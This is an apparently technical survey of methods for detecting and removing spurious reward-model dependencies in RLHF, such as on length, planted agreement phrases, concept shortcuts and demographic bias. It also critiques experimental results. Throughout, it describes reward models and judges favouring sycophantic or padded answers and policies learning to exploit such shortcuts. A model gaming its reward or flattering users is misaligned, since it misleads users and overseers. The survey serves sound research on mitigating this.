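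Length has a similar problem. A rewriter may drop details when it shortens a detailed answer, then add padding when it lengthens the result. In that case, RATE measures the effect of padding for answers that started long. For answers that started short, it may measure the effect of details that the rewriter added and then removed.

Rewriting a text to change its tone can also change its factual claims. GPT-4o made an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative by listing what the degree is *unable* to do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. We can't tell how much of this drop is due to tone and how much to the answer becoming wrong. Other texts have no tone to reverse. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size became one about folding them so that they're "annoyingly the same size".

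Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the instructions until the results look right. Testers would want to automate this at scale, but language models are unreliable checkers. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) found that they wrongly approved a passage with an altered claim more often when the alteration was part of a broader rewrite than when it stood alone, by 23 to 60 percentage points depending on the model. One model identified the change from "often" to "always" but labeled it minor and approved the passage. A checklist prevented most of these errors. Simple mechanical checks also help. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses rewrites to weight training data, discards rewrites that share too few words with the original and, in some domains, those that change its numbers.

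In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) question whether a careful edit is the right comparison. They wrote explicit causal models of texts such as job applications, and had GPT-4o turn the variables into prose. To create a counterfactual, they changed one variable, updated everything it influences, and generated the text again with the same fictional author and template. They then tested ways of predicting how a classifier or language model would respond to the change. The average error was 0.55 when a language model edited the original text, and 0.34 for the best matching method, which finds a similar existing text instead. Language-model edits had done better than matching on an earlier dataset with counterfactuals written by human editors.

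The study shows that edits can match what a human editor would write and still give a poor estimate of what happens when the attribute changes at its source. It doesn't show that RATE's estimates are wrong, because the two benchmarks measure different things. Changing an applicant's gender in LIBERTy can also change their education and work experience, whereas RATE tries to hold such consequences fixed. The study also tested neither reward models nor second rewrites.

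### An average of zero is not invariance

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to longer answers on programming questions and subtracts 0.5 from longer answers on trivia questions. If the test data contain equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, and even a perfect version of RATE would give zero. The reward still violates counterfactual invariance on every prompt, and a policy trained on it would learn to write longer answers to programming questions and shorter answers to trivia questions. Effects can also cancel within one type of question, if the score rises with length up to 300 words and then falls.

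If RATE's assumptions hold, a clearly nonzero average effect rules out invariance, but a zero average rules out only an effect that is consistently in one direction. Estimating the effect separately for each type of prompt would reveal the dependence in the programming and trivia example, but only if the tester thought to separate programming prompts from trivia prompts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* later used RATE's double rewrites but counted how often the version with more of a feature won, instead of averaging the effect. Preference models chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time. A win rate shows that effects differ in sign but ignores their size, so many small gains can outweigh a few large losses. Language models acting as judges chose the more sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of cases, against about 50% for people,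 so the effect of sycophancy on these judges departs from human preferences.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, object that RATE can only test attributes that someone has already thought of. They trained a language model to propose attributes that might explain why one response outscored another. They then checked each proposal by adding the attribute to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even after training, both changes moved the reward as predicted for only 38–48% of the proposals. Some of the failures are bad guesses, but adding worked more often than removing in eight of nine combinations of reward model and explainer. We would expect this if a single rewrite also polished the text and raised its score.

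Another way to stop opposite effects from cancelling is to square them. Shin and Sala (2026) do this in *VoirDire* for panels of language-model judges. They vary features such as verbosity and formatting, record how each judge's score changes, and give less weight to combinations of judges whose scores change a lot. On Yelp reviews, the panel's scores had an average error of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. For a single reward model, their measure is the mean squared change in score. In the programming and trivia example, it is 0.25, while the average effect is zero.

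Squaring has a cost, because the rewriter's incidental changes no longer cancel either. Let τ be the effect of length on one response and Δ the difference between its two rewrites. Under RATE's assumptions:

E[Δ²] = E[τ²] + 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance that incidental changes add to the score of a single rewrite. It may well be large, since *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing the answer format of math problems could cut a reward model's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Even a length-invariant reward could therefore have a large mean squared change.

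A tester can estimate the noise by independently rewriting the same response twice to the same length and scoring both rewrites. The squared difference between the two scores averages 2σ², and subtracting it leaves E[τ²], which is zero only if length has no effect on the score of practically every response in the audit distribution. A trained policy may write responses unlike those in that distribution, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's measured sensitivity carries over to the policy.

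## Penalising dependence on a surface feature during training

If a reward model responds to length, an engineer can try to remove that dependence during training. Wang and colleagues built a causal reward model for this purpose by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty is zero when short and long answers have the same distribution of rewards, and it grows as the distributions move apart. The method needs the length of each response but no rewritten answers, and the rest of the RLHF procedure stays the same.

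### A distance between two sets of rewards

Comparing average rewards would miss some kinds of dependence. A reward model could give every short answer 0, half the long answers 1 and the other half −1, and the averages would be equal. Wang and colleagues therefore use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard definition:

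MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of E[h(a)] − E[h(b)] over all functions h of size at most 1

Here a is a reward drawn from P, such as the distribution of rewards for long answers, and b is a reward drawn from Q, the distribution for short answers. A function h that rises with the reward detects a difference in averages, while one that is high at the extremes and low in the middle detects a difference in spread. The size of h is limited because doubling h would otherwise double the distance.

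Nobody has to search through the functions. Their size depends on a kernel, k(a, b), which measures how similar two rewards are, and the squared distance can be written in terms of the kernel alone:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

The first two terms are the average similarity of two rewards from the same group, and the last is the average similarity of rewards from different groups. A common similarity measure is the Gaussian kernel, such as k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which gives identical rewards a similarity of 1. If every long answer scored 1 and every short one scored 0, MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.79. In the example with equal averages, it would be 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.35, so the penalty would detect that dependence too. During training, engineers estimate each term by averaging over pairs of responses.

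### From two groups to thirty bins

Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by length and compare every bin with every other. The full loss is:

Loss(θ) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ MMD²(P_m, P_m′)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The sum runs over pairs of bins, P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the unconditional version, the only one of the two that follows from the paper's causal graph. The conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, and on ordinary comparisons it can push a reward model towards favouring length.

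In their length experiment, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. The penalty is a sum over pairs of bins, not an average, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten bins to 435 with thirty. The same λ therefore counts almost ten times as heavily with thirty bins, if the gaps between bins are of similar size. Estimates also get noisier, because a batch of 128 comparisons contains 256 responses, and thirty equally full bins would hold only eight or nine each, or about four in the conditional version.

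Using fewer, wider bins causes a different problem, because the reward can still depend on length within a bin. If one bin runs from 200 to 400 words, the reward could rise steadily across it and drop back at the start of the next. Every bin could then have the same distribution of rewards, but the policy would still learn to write responses of just under 400 words.

The strength of the penalty, λ, also has to be limited. A reward model that gives every response the same score incurs no penalty, but it can't predict preferences. Veitch and colleagues proposed this kind of penalty for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. When λ was too high, one of their classifiers gave the same output for every input.

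Wang and colleagues' paper is ambiguous about what the penalty applies to. In the loss formula, it applies to the reward, but in the surrounding text it applies to the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, the list of numbers from which the model computes the reward. If the representation has the same distribution at every length, so does the reward, but the reverse doesn't hold. Penalising the representation is therefore stricter and can remove more useful information.

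### A phrase planted in the chosen answers

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They made 1,727 examples by adapting a dataset from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses and ordinary conversations. They then trained the reward models and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a policy on each one. The reward models stayed fixed while the policies wrote new responses.

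The researchers sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. The reported rate of sycophancy, averaged over three PPO runs, was 92.67% with the standard reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. We would expect this order because the label came before the phrase, so even a perfectly invariant reward violates the unconditional requirement.

The sizes of the differences are harder to interpret because the paper describes the measure in two incompatible ways. It first describes checking whether *any* of the 50 responses contains the phrase, but then reports the results as the percentage of prompts for which *all* 50 were sycophantic. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a rate of 19.78% would mean that about 0.4% of responses contained it under the first definition, and about 97% under the second.

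Fine-tuning had also taught the policy to use the phrase before PPO began, and an invariant reward would not train it to stop. If one response containing the phrase was enough to count, the conditional reward model probably discouraged the phrase instead of ignoring it. If all 50 responses had to contain it, the policy may still have used it most of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the policy used the phrase before PPO, which would help to settle this.

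The user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." was always true. Sharma and colleagues use "sycophancy" for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They found that both people and preference models sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one. A policy could stop using the planted phrase and still endorse users' mistakes. Detecting this would require prompts in which the user is wrong.

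Because the phrase was planted, it would also have been easy to test the reward model's invariance directly by deleting the phrase and scoring the response again. Veitch and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers that predicted the star rating of clothing reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" so that their spelling correlated with the rating, then switched the spelling and checked whether the prediction changed. The prediction changed for 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best unconditional penalty, which also reduced accuracy. Here too the label came before the text, since reviewers write to explain a rating.

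Their closest parallel to preference data was a classifier that predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, because readers vote after the review is written. The unconditional penalty was the appropriate one for this task, and it made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones. The researchers had created the association between sentiment and helpfulness by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful.

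Another team later tested the MMD penalty in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, planting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" again in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses. At test time, they added it to both kinds of response at the same rate. A standard reward model trained on this data picked the preferred response 59.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. The MMD penalty raised accuracy to 67.1%, recovering about 70% of the loss. On datasets unlike the training data, the model trained without the phrase reached 59.7%, and the penalty raised accuracy from 53.9% to 57.9%, again recovering about 70% of the loss.

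### Length on Alpaca

For their length experiment, Wang and colleagues used human-style comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses. They trained 60 policies, one for each combination of three bin counts, five penalty strengths and four KL coefficients. Their baseline was a standard reward model with a fixed amount subtracted for length. They tuned that amount along with the learning rate and KL coefficient, which produced 56 policies. The comparison is useful because this subtraction is the simplest remedy available.

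Both versions of the penalty outperformed the baseline in comparisons with the fine-tuned model that PPO started from. The best penalised policies also had an advantage over the best baseline policies. Wang and colleagues present these results only as plots, and what they call a win rate is not the usual one:

Score = 50 + (percentage of wins − percentage of losses)

A policy that wins 60% of its comparisons and loses 40% scores 70 on this scale, compared with an ordinary win rate of 60. Scores on this scale are therefore twice as far from 50 as ordinary win rates.

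Wang and colleagues also sampled 50 responses to each prompt and had reward models rank them. Reward models trained with a stronger penalty ranked short responses higher. They take this as evidence of a smaller length bias. That may be right, but a reward model that had begun to favour brevity would show the same trend. To tell the two apart, they would need responses of different lengths and known equal quality.

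The independent test in *Factored Causal Representation Learning* also covered length, using mathematics problems, where the baseline reward models tended to favour *shorter* solutions. The MMD penalty slightly improved accuracy, from 67.9% to 69.3% on problems like those in training and from 83.0% to 83.6% on other problem sets. Some dependence on length remained. Among correct solutions grouped by length, the groups' average rewards had a standard deviation of 0.09 with the penalty, compared with 0.03 for the paper's own CausalRM, which has no explicit length penalty.

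### Reviews of restaurants, films and shoes

The third experiment concerned a shortcut that *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had found in text classifiers. If most training reviews mentioning food are positive, a classifier may label any review mentioning food as positive. Wang and colleagues filtered reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon's shoe department to strengthen such associations. They turned each review into a preference pair by asking for its sentiment, with the correct label ("positive" or "negative") as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

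Zhou and colleagues' measure of bias compares a classifier's accuracy on reviews that mention the concept with its accuracy on reviews that don't. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of positive reviews right when they mention food and 85% when they don't, a difference of +10 points. On negative reviews it gets 80% right with food and 90% without, a difference of −10. The bias is the first difference minus the second, 10 − (−10) = 20. A positive value means that mentioning the concept pushes the classifier towards "positive", and a negative value means that it pushes the classifier towards "negative". The table gives this bias, followed by accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, for policies trained with each reward model.

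| Concept | Standard | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (Yelp) | 18.88; 71.47% | 6.86; 98.35% | 0.52; 99.04% |
| Service (Yelp) | −15.54; 71.43% | −3.56; 97.21% | −0.61; 97.56% |
| Food (Yelp) | 7.31; 67.48% | −0.86; 97.57% | 0.71; 99.09% |
| Music (IMDB) | 13.49; 73.98% | 9.52; 88.35% | 2.86; 55.73% |
| Acting (IMDB) | −20.94; 71.81% | −13.24; 86.17% | −7.68; 60.64% |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 20.09; 75.78% | 12.41; 89.45% | 7.99; 56.35% |
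| Size (Amazon) | −4.05; 54.08% | −1.58; 53.26% | −2.37; 85.87% |
| Colour (Amazon) | 15.48; 72.47% | 3.93; 70.41% | 2.45; 80.73% |
| Style (Amazon) | −10.16; 74.35% | −1.49; 72.20% | −0.70; 80.64% |

Both versions reduced the size of the bias for all nine concepts, and the conditional version reduced it more for eight of them. On Yelp, both also raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

On IMDB, the conditional version made the policy a much worse classifier. Accuracy fell from 73.98% to 55.73% on reviews that mention music, and from 75.54% to 54.84% on reviews that don't mention acting. Zhou and colleagues measure accuracy on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so random guessing would score about 50%. Random guessing would also show no bias, because its accuracy would be the same with and without the concept. Some of the reduction in bias on IMDB may therefore have come from the policy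 getting worse at classifying sentiment.

The unconditional version did much better than the conditional one on IMDB, with accuracy of 85% or more throughout. On Amazon, the conditional version raised accuracy for every concept, while the unconditional version left it about the same or slightly lower. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for this difference to future work. They used different penalty strengths for the two versions, for example 3 for the unconditional and 0.3 for the conditional on IMDB, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating chosen from rejected responses.

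The standard reward model was a weak baseline. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained with it were only 70–78% accurate, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reached about 89–91% by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a far smaller language model, on IMDB reviews filtered in a similar way. Something other than the planted associations probably lowered the policies' accuracy. The direction of the bias also suggests this, because the filtering should have linked acting and style with positive reviews, yet the standard policies were less likely to call a review positive when it mentioned either.

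If the unconditional penalty was applied to the rewards, its success is puzzling. The concept is in the prompt, so the chosen and rejected responses share it. A reward model could always give 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative" when a review mentions food, and otherwise give 1 to the correct label and 0 to the wrong one. Each review enters training with both labels, so half the rewards are 1 and half are 0 whether or not the review mentions food. The unconditional penalty is therefore zero, even though the model ignores the correct label whenever a review mentions food.

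The conditional penalty would detect this dependence if some of the reviews mentioning food are negative, because the correct label for those reviews would score 0, while the correct label for every review without food would score 1. This may be why the conditional version usually reduced bias more. If Wang and colleagues penalised the reward model's internal representation, the unconditional version could still have worked by making it harder for the model to distinguish reviews that mention food from those that don't.

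### Decisions about people

The last experiment tested whether the penalty could reduce discrimination. Wang and colleagues searched HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between assistant responses, for words related to age, gender, race and other characteristics, and kept 35,567 examples. They defined 60 bins from four age groups, three gender categories and five racial groups. Keywords only roughly identify who a text is about, because some on the list, such as "old" and "white", can also describe objects.

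The policy evaluation used questions from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), which ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. "Yes" is always the favourable outcome. Some questions state the person's race and gender, while others imply them through a name. A regression estimates how each characteristic changes the log-odds of "yes" relative to a 60-year-old white man. Coefficients can be positive or negative, and values closer to zero mean less discrimination.

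| Policy | Explicit, average | Implicit gender | Implicit race | Implicit age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 |
| Standard reward model | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |

The explicit questions already showed little discrimination. On the implicit ones, the average coefficient fell from 0.224 with the standard reward model to 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement was in discrimination by age. A coefficient of 0.261 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to about 56%, while 0.036 raises it to 51%. Discrimination by race fell only slightly with the unconditional penalty, and the conditional penalty made discrimination by gender worse than before PPO or with the standard reward model.

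These results come from a better test of invariance than the others, because the questions change only a person's characteristics within each scenario. However, the test measures the policy's invariance, not the reward model's. The results table also has no margins of error, so differences such as 0.213 against 0.230 are hard to judge. GPT-4o's comparisons of the penalised and standard policies on 1,000 ordinary prompts from HH-RLHF showed little change in general quality.

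### When longer answers really are better

In all four experiments, Wang and colleagues treated the feature as irrelevant to quality. That assumption can fail for length. Suppose 80% of long answers are good and 20% of short ones are. A perfectly enforced penalty would give both groups the same distribution of rewards. If the reward model still ranks good answers above poor ones of the same length, the top 20% of rewards in each group would go to good answers, but the next 60% would go to good long answers and poor short ones. Three-quarters of the good long answers would therefore get the same rewards as poor short ones.

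Whether this is a flaw depends on why long answers are better. If greater length adds useful detail, a reward that is invariant to length can't credit that detail, so the penalty works as specified. If skilled writers produce answers that are both better and longer, the penalty removes information about quality that invariance to padding would keep. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too conservative in cases of this second kind.

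The small gains in accuracy on mathematics suggest that a moderate penalty may do little harm. But the designer has to choose its strength, and can't tell from the standard preference data whether a fall in accuracy comes from removing a bias or from removing information about quality. If raters favour long answers partly out of bias and partly because those answers are better, removing either influence makes the model worse at predicting their choices.

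Like RATE, the penalty covers only features that someone has thought of, and the designer also has to label the feature in every response. Length is easy to measure, but a person or another model would have to judge each response for flattery or false confidence.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that suppressing particular features doesn't encourage a reward model to base its scores on what the prompt asks for. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone, reasoning that a response that addresses the prompt should contain enough information for the reconstruction. They then trained a reward model to give lower scores to responses with large reconstruction errors. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from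 83.22% to 86.83%, without labels for length or tone.

The decoder picked the original response over a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it did no better than chance at telling the responses people chose from the ones they rejected, since a wrong answer can address the prompt as closely as a right one. Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, but the decoder can score a refusal as off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the correction off for pairs in which the chosen response has a much larger reconstruction error than the rejected one.

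## Splitting the reward model's representation in two

A designer can only penalise dependence on features that someone has thought of and measured. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to avoid this limit with CausalRM, a reward model that divides its internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts. The reward depends on only one part, and the other is meant to capture length, flattery and anything else that shouldn't affect the reward. The paper calls the parts causal and non-causal, but "reward part" and "leftover part" describe them without assuming that the method works.

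*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already trained a reward model with two heads. It rewarded one head for correlating with length, penalised the other for doing so, and discarded the length head before training the policy. CausalRM receives no measurements of length, so its training loss has to separate the information using only people's choices.

### What each term of the loss prevents

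The language model inside CausalRM turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h. A further layer, the encoder, converts h into a reward part of 128 numbers and a leftover part of 512. During training, each of these is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on h. With the weights used in the experiments, the encoder minimises:

Loss = L_pref + 0.001 KL_reward + 0.001 KL_leftover + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv

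L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss, with rewards computed from the reward part alone. It prevents the reward part from losing information that predicts people's choices. With only this term, CausalRM would be an ordinary reward model and would learn to use length.

The two KL terms limit how much information each part holds. They measure how far each number's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a number with mean μ and variance s², the cost is:

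½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A number that is pure noise for every response adds nothing to the total. One with a mean of 2 for long answers and −2 for short ones, and a variance of 0.25, adds about 2.3 for each response. The total, averaged over responses, is an upper bound on the information a part holds about h, so the constraint stops the reward part from copying h. But information about length adds as much to the total as equally detailed information about correctness.

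L_rec is the squared error when a decoder rebuilds h from both parts together. Without this term, the leftover part could be pure noise, which minimizes its KL term and predicts nothing. CausalRM would then be a reward model with an information constraint and an unused leftover part.

L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a second scoring head that learns to predict people's choices from the leftover part. The adversary minimises this loss while the encoder maximises it. Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, achieves both in one training step. It passes the leftover part to the adversary unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient that goes back to the encoder.

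Suppose one number in the leftover part is higher by 1 for the chosen response, and the adversary gives that number a weight of 1. The adversary's loss is log(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.31, and a wider gap would lower it further. Because of the reversed sign, the encoder narrows the gap. At a gap of zero, the adversary does no better than chance, and its loss is 0.69. If the encoder makes the gap negative, the adversary can change the sign of its weight and predict the preference from the gap again. This term therefore keeps information that predicts preference out of the part that the reward doesn't use.

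### Better rewards and better policies

For the mathematics experiments, the researchers built reward models and policies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained the policies with PPO. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, InfoRM, and GoalRM. InfoRM has an information constraint but no leftover part, and GoalRM uses a contrastive loss to separate good responses from bad ones. In each table cell, the first number is for problems like those in training and the second is for other problem sets.

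| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Policy's accuracy on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9%; 83.0% | 67.8%; 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%; 82.5% | 48.0%; 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%; 82.2% | 72.5%; 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%; 85.6% | 74.0%; 89.6% |

Before RLHF, the policy scored 66.9% and 80.0%. InfoRM ranked solutions almost as well as the standard reward model, but the policy trained on it increasingly left out the boxed final answer that the grader checked. Again, the reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs did not predict the policy's performance well. GoalRM came within 1.5 points of CausalRM without splitting the representation, so most of the improvement over the standard reward model doesn't require the split.

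In the dialogue experiments, CausalRM raised reward accuracy from 70.6% to 72.3% on data similar to the training data and from 59.7% to 62.3% on other datasets. Qwen3-Max was used to compare the trained policies' responses. On data similar to the training data, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the standard reward model's policy and lost 12.1%, with the rest tied. On other datasets, it won 51.3% and lost 16.1%. Its lead over the GoalRM policy was smaller, at 42.3% to 16.1% on similar data and 31.6% to 17.8% on other datasets. Results were broadly similar with two other language models as judges. However, these win rates aren't adjusted for length, and language-model judges can have the same weaknesses as reward models.

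### Less sensitive to length and to a planted phrase

When correct mathematics solutions were grouped by length, the groups' average rewards from CausalRM had a standard deviation of 0.03. In another experiment, replacing only the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's reward by 0.76 on average. If the two experiments used the same scale, length made little difference to the average reward compared with correctness.

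The answer-editing experiment is the closest the paper comes to testing cause and effect directly. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases when a correct answer became wrong, and rose in 86.6% when a wrong answer became correct. For the standard reward model, the figures were 65.0% and 63.7%. Both kinds of edit make the answer inconsistent with the working above it, so a penalty for inconsistency can't explain why the reward fell in one case and rose in the other. The experiment shows that CausalRM responds to correctness, which should affect the reward, but it doesn't test invariance. That would require padding a solution without changing its reasoning or answer, then checking whether the reward stays the same.

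In the planted-prefix test, "Sure, here is the response:" opens 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and 30% of each in the test data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost compared with the same kind of model trained and tested without the prefix.

| Reward model | Familiar data | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.4 | 5.8 |
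| GoalRM | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| InfoRM | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| CausalRM | 1.7 | 1.1 |

On familiar data, the standard reward model scored 59.2% and CausalRM scored 70.6%. The standard model's score is about as low as it would be if the model always chose the response with the prefix when only one had it. If the researchers added the prefix to each response independently, that was the case in 42% of test pairs. A model that always chose the response with the prefix would be right in half of those pairs. With the standard model's usual accuracy of 70.6% on the other pairs, it would score about 62% overall.

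### What makes the reward part causal

CausalRM's loss depends only on the texts and the recorded choices. Suppose longer answers tend to contain more detail, and one population of raters values detail while another values length. If the two populations produce the same comparisons, CausalRM has the same loss for both, so training has no basis for splitting the representation differently, even though the causes of the choices differ.

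The loss even seems to push spurious features in the wrong direction. A spurious feature, by definition, predicts preference in the training data. In the planted-prefix data, a rule that chose the response with the prefix, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time. If the leftover part recorded the prefix, the adversary could use it to predict choices, so the adversarial loss pushes the encoder to remove it. The preference loss pushes the encoder to put it in the reward part. An adversary can instead target a labelled variable, such as the type of user who wrote a prompt, but this one targets preference, so it pushes spurious features out of the part that was supposed to absorb them.

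The information constraints seem to be important to CausalRM's strong resistance to the prefix. In this test, removing both constraints lowered accuracy on familiar data by 24.6 points, while removing the reconstruction term lowered it by 0.4. InfoRM, which has no leftover part, also resisted the prefix fairly well. But the prefix is a single yes-or-no fact that predicts most of the training labels, so we would expect an information constraint to keep it. The result is useful evidence that CausalRM is robust, but the loss doesn't explain why.

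*Factored Causal Representation Learning* includes a proof of identification, which means that the learned reward part contains exactly the information in the true causal factors, perhaps encoded differently. The proof assumes that the data come from several environments and that only the spurious features behave differently between them. For example, long answers might be common in one dataset and rare in another, while quality has the same distribution in both. It also assumes that the learned reward part has the same distribution in every environment. A reward part that depended on length would violate this assumption, because its distribution would change with the environment. The reward part can therefore depend only on the causal factors. Finally, the proof assumes that the reward part predicts reward as well as the causal factors do, and that none of the information in those factors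 is redundant. The reward part must then contain all of that information.

The argument is valid, but the theorem assumes the invariance that the method was supposed to produce. CausalRM's training doesn't use environments, and no term in its loss makes the reward part's distribution the same across them. The paper calls recovering causal mechanisms from observational preference data "a known open challenge". Its experiments show reduced sensitivity to two spurious features, but its proof doesn't establish that training finds the causal ones.

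Even true identification might not give the designer what they want. The theorem defines the causal factors as whatever determines the reward behind the labels, so if raters like padding for its own sake, padding counts as a causal factor, and a perfect split would put it in the reward part.

### What else could identify the split

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that identification is possible with more information. Their first result assumes the designer has measured the spurious feature, such as each response's length. If the features related to length vary enough with it, the designer can recover all the hidden features that are independent of length. Like the discrepancy penalty, keeping only these features excludes more than invariance requires. For example, it excludes writing ability if able writers also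 write more.

Their second result uses several raters with different biases instead of the measurement. Every rater must respond to all the features that should count, and no spurious feature may influence every rater. If one rater likes long answers and another doesn't care, their disagreement shows that length isn't a preference they share, but if every rater likes long answers, length is indistinguishable from a feature that should count. The proof also assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the hidden features.

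Ng and colleagues tested only the version that uses a measurement. They added agreement phrases to the training data and varied how often the phrases appeared with correct answers in the test data. Their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' discrepancy penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

Lu and colleagues use the prompt as the extra source of information. They trained their prompt decoder on four responses to each prompt, written in different styles by different sources. The style varies while the prompt stays the same, so the decoder should learn to rely on what the responses share. Let s be the decoder's reconstruction error, with s_w for the chosen response and s_l for the rejected one. The reward model then minimises:

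Loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k(s_w − s_l))

If we define f = r + ks, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for f. The best f is therefore the ordinary reward, and the best r is the ordinary reward minus ks. Lu and colleagues prove this and argue that the correction stops stylistic features such as length from confounding the reward, because s hardly depends on them. But if s hardly depends on length, subtracting ks leaves the ordinary reward's dependence on length almost unchanged.

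The proof that s hardly depends on style also assumes that style is independent of the prompt. Length violates this assumption if programming questions draw long answers and trivia questions draw short ones.

The trained model can't have come close to the exact solution. For the larger model, k was 64,000, and s_w exceeded s_l by more than 0.005 in about 7% of training pairs. At that k, a difference of 0.005 corresponds to 320 points of reward, and a gap of only 3 points implies a 95% chance of winning. A reward with corrections this large would mostly rank responses by s, which predicts people's choices no better than chance, but the trained model's accuracy on RewardBench rose.

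The correction may work more like a filter on the training pairs. Lu and colleagues switch it on only after the first pass through the data. If the chosen response's error is then 0.001 higher than the rejected one's, the pair gets a bonus of 64 points and the model learns almost nothing from it. If the error is 0.001 lower, the model learns from the pair at full strength. The second pass would therefore concentrate on pairs in which people chose the response that better matched the prompt.

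This may be a sensible way to select data, and some of the results are encouraging. When the researchers compared lengthened and shortened versions of responses, the ordinary reward model chose one of the two versions 24.6% of the time, and the corrected model chose it 48.0% of the time, close to an even split. The corrected model also preferred a long response that stayed on topic to one that drifted in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%. But the researchers chose k by its score on RewardBench, so the improvement on that benchmark is probably somewhat inflated. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions also fell, from 89.73% to 88.24%.

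They tested the corrected reward by sampling eight responses to each prompt from a fixed model and keeping the one with the highest reward, without training a policy on it. The win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 40.99%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94% and the average response became about 3% shorter. Choosing among eight responses puts far less optimization pressure on a reward model than PPO does. A policy trained against this reward could also learn to repeat the prompt's content in its answers, which might lower the reconstruction error without improving them.

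## Training on rewritten and mismatched answers

Penalties and split representations change how the reward model learns from the existing comparisons. An engineer can instead keep the loss almost unchanged and add comparisons in which the shortcut fails. For example, if long answers win most of the original pairs, the new pairs should include long answers that lose.

One such method borrows answers from other prompts, and two others have a language model rewrite answers. They are easy to compare on a single prompt, which asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The chosen answer, about 135 words long, names greenhouse gases and land use, explains how each warms the planet, and adds that there are other causes. The rejected answer, about 64 words long, names the same two causes but doesn't mention that the gases trap heat, and it refers to a missing "Table 1".

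### Borrowing answers from other prompts

An answer's length and formatting depend only on the answer, while its quality also depends on the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) separates quality from length and formatting by training the reward model on data that includes answers to other prompts.

For each prompt, they draw two other examples at random, such as one about a play and one about a type of serial cable. These add four answers to the original two. The six answers can form 15 pairs, and fixed rules label every pair except the original comparison.

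| Pair shown with the global-warming question | Number of pairs | Label | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
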